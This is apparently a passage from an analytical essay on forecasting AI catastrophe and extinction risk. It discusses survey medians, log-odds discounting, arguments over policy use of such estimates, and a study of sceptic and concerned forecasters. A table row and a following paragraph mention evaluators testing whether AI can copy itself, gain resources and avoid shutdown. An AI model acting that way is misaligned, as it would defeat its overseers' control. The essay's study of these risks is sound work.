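The rapid-progress forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year, the total by 2100 would be about 14%. The median expert therefore seems to expect the annual risk to fall if humanity gets through the next few decades, although the medians for different dates can come from different people.

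In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. The panel's estimate was lower, even assuming rapid progress. But the panel includes many economists and policy researchers, so the difference doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried.

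As with the 2022 tournament, the absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would be almost no evidence of the panel's accuracy. A smaller event in the same survey is a better test. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurred, it had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16–18% by that date.

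Even if the question about the smaller event resolved yes, most of the larger question would remain open. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The larger event, killing 10% of the world's population, would mean over 800 million deaths, at least 16 million times the smaller event's threshold.

### Why waiting until 2100 would settle so little

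In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%. The evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03.

If humanity survived, someone who had initially thought the two estimates equally credible would be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' number. Reaching odds of ten to one in its favour would take about 86 independent centuries of survival. Extinction would favour the experts' number by nearly eight to one, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

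### Discounting a forecast

Many people respond to this lack of evidence by discounting the estimates. Discounting moves a forecast towards whatever probability a person would hold without it, called a prior, and that isn't necessarily close to zero. One method is to average the two in log-odds. If p is the forecast, q is the prior and w is the weight on the forecast, the result, r, is given by

ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) = w ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + (1 − w) ln(q ÷ (1 − q)).

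Two people who give a forecast the same partial weight can end up on opposite sides of it if their priors differ. Suppose both give half weight, in log-odds, to a 3% forecast, which has log-odds of −3.48. A person with a prior of 0.1% (−6.91) ends at −5.19, or about 0.55%. A person with a prior of 10% (−2.20) ends at −2.84, or about 5.5%.

| Weight on the 3% forecast | With a prior of 0.1% | With a prior of 10% |
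|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.14% | 8.9% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

If two people start with different views of AI risk, they will disagree more when they trust a long-range forecast less, because each relies more on their starting view. The unreliability of long-range forecasts is therefore a reason to lower an estimate only for someone who already has a reason to think the risk is low.

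The result also depends on the method of averaging. With a prior of 0.1%, averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds would give 1.55%, almost three times as much. Adjusting a forecast toward the prior can also repeat a discount the forecaster has already made. Someone whose reasoning points to 10% may have reported 3% because they doubt that reasoning.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

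Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but argue that these estimates have no reliable basis. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There are no comparable past cases of extinction from AI and no established theory of it, so forecasters can rely only on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave extinction at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of superforecasters gave it a chance too small to see on the published graph.

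They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting, and little evidence arrives to change their minds. Sempere's observations support the idea that this selection affects estimates, but not that it always raises them. Samotsvety expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, although both groups had strong short-range forecasting records.

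Another of their arguments for upward bias is weaker. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% for an event that then happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of a range. But if a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure, their probability for the event should be the average, 0.505%, which also gets the best expected log score. That is about 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it isn't biased upward.

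The most important argument in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a number that the forecaster can't justify doesn't provide one. The essay is more favorable to forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because a good record on those gives some reason to expect good forecasts in future.

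The standard reply is that decisions depend on the size of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The rule is worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1,

which means a probability above 1%. A government that weighs only these costs and benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were lower than that. The calculation doesn't require a precise estimate, only a judgement about which side of 1% the risk is on. If the catastrophe would cost 100,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the superforecasters' median and the experts' median would both support the rule.

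One commenter on the essay argued that the uncertainty also counts against the essay's own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about a risk they consider impossible to estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the commenter asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but has no bearing on how high the risk is.

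The other commenter's point is a problem for the calculation above, which needs an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk. A forecast of extinction by 2100 doesn't provide one. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to build a useful product. I think this is a better objection to using the published numbers than the lack of a track record, since even a perfectly calibrated 3% wouldn't show which policies to adopt.

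### How fading predictability affects long-term choices

Philosophers have a similar debate about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. One objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests this objection with a model in which an action slightly raises the chance of a better future, but each year something else may cancel the difference it made. Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts with horizons longer than a century, so the model has to assume a yearly chance of cancellation, r.

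In one version of the model, civilisation spreads through space and the value at stake grows with the cube of time. Spending $1 million on vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives. Under mostly cautious assumptions, spending it on preventing extinction does more good if r, the yearly chance that the difference it makes is wiped out, is below about 0.0135%. At that rate, the difference would have an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years.

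The result is extremely sensitive to r. Ignoring everything but the cubic growth, the expected value is proportional to

∫₀^∞ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴,

so dividing r by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. Even a 0.1% chance that r is ten times lower than expected would account for about 90% of the total. This helps explain Tarsney's mixed conclusion. Longtermism looks robust for someone willing to act on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. For someone who isn't, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

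Extinction by 2100 would kill everyone alive at the time, so people don't need to be longtermists to care about it. The model matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention if the chance of success is tiny.

In a 2025 book chapter, *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, Bernard and Vivalt ask how far ahead forecasting skill extends. According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay written in response, they conclude that near-term forecasting can be informative but is fragile when conditions change. The essay proposes a simple model in which forecasting skill h years ahead is e^(−kh) and the stakes grow as e^(gh), so the value of acting on a forecast rises with its horizon only if g is greater than k.

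The 25-year study allows a rough guess at k. Between ten and 25 years, the experts' skill score fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on nuclear weapons and from 0.36 to 0.12 on borders, which implies yearly declines of about 2% and 7%. If these rates held for forecasts 75 years ahead, skill would be 0.19 on nuclear weapons and 0.003 on borders. Two points can't establish that the exponential model is right. Even if it is, experts might know something useful about AI risk in 2100 or practically nothing.

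The danger doesn't get smaller when forecasters lose skill, so their estimates should return to the prior, as in the discounting example. Multiplying by e^(−kh) makes more sense for the benefits of a particular action than for the risk, because those benefits average out to zero if nobody can tell whether the action will help or harm.

### The search for questions that would change people's minds

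If 2100 is too long to wait for an answer, another option is to look for earlier questions whose answers should change people's estimates. The most thorough attempt is the 2023 follow-up to the 2022 tournament, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The follow-up brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

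Participants debated online and in moderated video calls, and had to summarize each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all to resolve by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of these into forecasts that took about ten minutes each, and four into forecasts that took about an hour.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

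The researchers measured how useful each question was by how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty. For a probability p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

and the expected fall in H is also the expected improvement in the person's log score. Suppose someone at 25% thinks a question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. H is 0.562 now and would average 0.533 afterwards, so the question provides about 5% of the information that knowing the future would. This is typical of the concerned participants' best questions. For the median sceptic, the best question provided about 10%.

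Sceptics could hardly have expected large changes in their own estimates. A rational forecaster expects future revisions to average zero, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%.

The table shows six of the questions. All the figures are group medians.

| By 2030, will... | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
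|---|---|---|---|---|
| three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| superforecasters' median for AI extinction reach 5%? | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| two major powers be in a declared war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
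| the US require testing of AI before release? | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solve novel mathematics problems? | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The question may be a sensible one, but it doesn't specify what evidence would persuade those people.

Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group thought the mathematics question was likely to resolve yes, but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Going by the medians, this should barely change the sceptics' estimate of the risk and should slightly lower the concerned group's. Forecasters can therefore badly underestimate AI's abilities without having underestimated its danger, at least by their own reasoning.

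Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean on the question expected to narrow the gap most, which was about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Some thought a yes would confirm the danger, while others thought it would show that testing worked and push governments to act. These views partly cancel out in the group's median.

Most of these forecasts took only ten minutes, and with 11 people in each group, few of the rankings are reliable. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which could matter more than any single answer.

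Much of the remaining disagreement was about starting assumptions, which correspond to the priors in the discounting example. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

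Each side also argued that the other's outcome required too many things to happen. If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 33%. But if survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. The arithmetic can't show which description is right, and the steps probably aren't independent in either case.

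The groups may disagree less about policy than about probability. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, compared with the concerned group's median of 32%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Both medians would be high enough to justify a rule that is worth adopting at any risk above 0.5%.

### Conditional forecasts and the judgement of later panels

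The risk estimates in the table above are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. People can interpret such questions in two ways, because strict AI laws might reduce the risk, but their passage might also be a sign that AI had become more dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered both. If so, a government can't tell from their answers whether passing the laws would help.

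Conditional forecasts can still test how well experts understand the way capability turns into harm, which benchmark forecasts don't cover. The LEAP panel's median expert expected Americans to report $35 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. After 2030, researchers can compare the actual losses with the forecast for whichever scenario happened. An accurate forecast would be modest evidence that the experts understand AI's dangers, though fraud is very different from mass death.

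Risk forecasts can also change what happens. If a high forecast persuades governments to act and the danger passes, the forecast will look too high. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts avoids this problem, but as Sempere points out, nobody can resolve that question once someone has acted.

The last substitute is to ask forecasters what a panel will think later and score them against the panel's answer. The 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring was similar, except that participants predicted other people's current views. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that method worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt it would work for human extinction from AI, because it assumes extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Participants in a new tournament could also copy the published medians from 2022.

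Suppose the true risk is 10%, but a panel estimates 1% today and will still estimate 1% in 2030. If forecasts are scored against the panel's 2030 estimate, someone who answers 1% gets a perfect score, while someone who correctly answers 10% scores badly. A later panel is a better judge if it has seen important new evidence by then, such as how more capable systems behave.

Most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate group about 2100 after that. On the question about compulsory testing, for example, a yes would favour the concerned group's forecast over the sceptics' by eight to one, and a no would favour the sceptics' by 4.5 to one, although neither group thought the answer would affect the risk.

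Suppose someone considers the two groups equally credible about 2100 and thinks there is a 30% chance that accuracy on such questions carries over. If the results favour one group by eight to one, confidence in that group's view of 2100 should rise from 50% to

0.3 × 8/9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%.

If accuracy were certain to carry over, it would rise to 89%. The 30% is an assumption, and no existing dataset is large enough to estimate it well.
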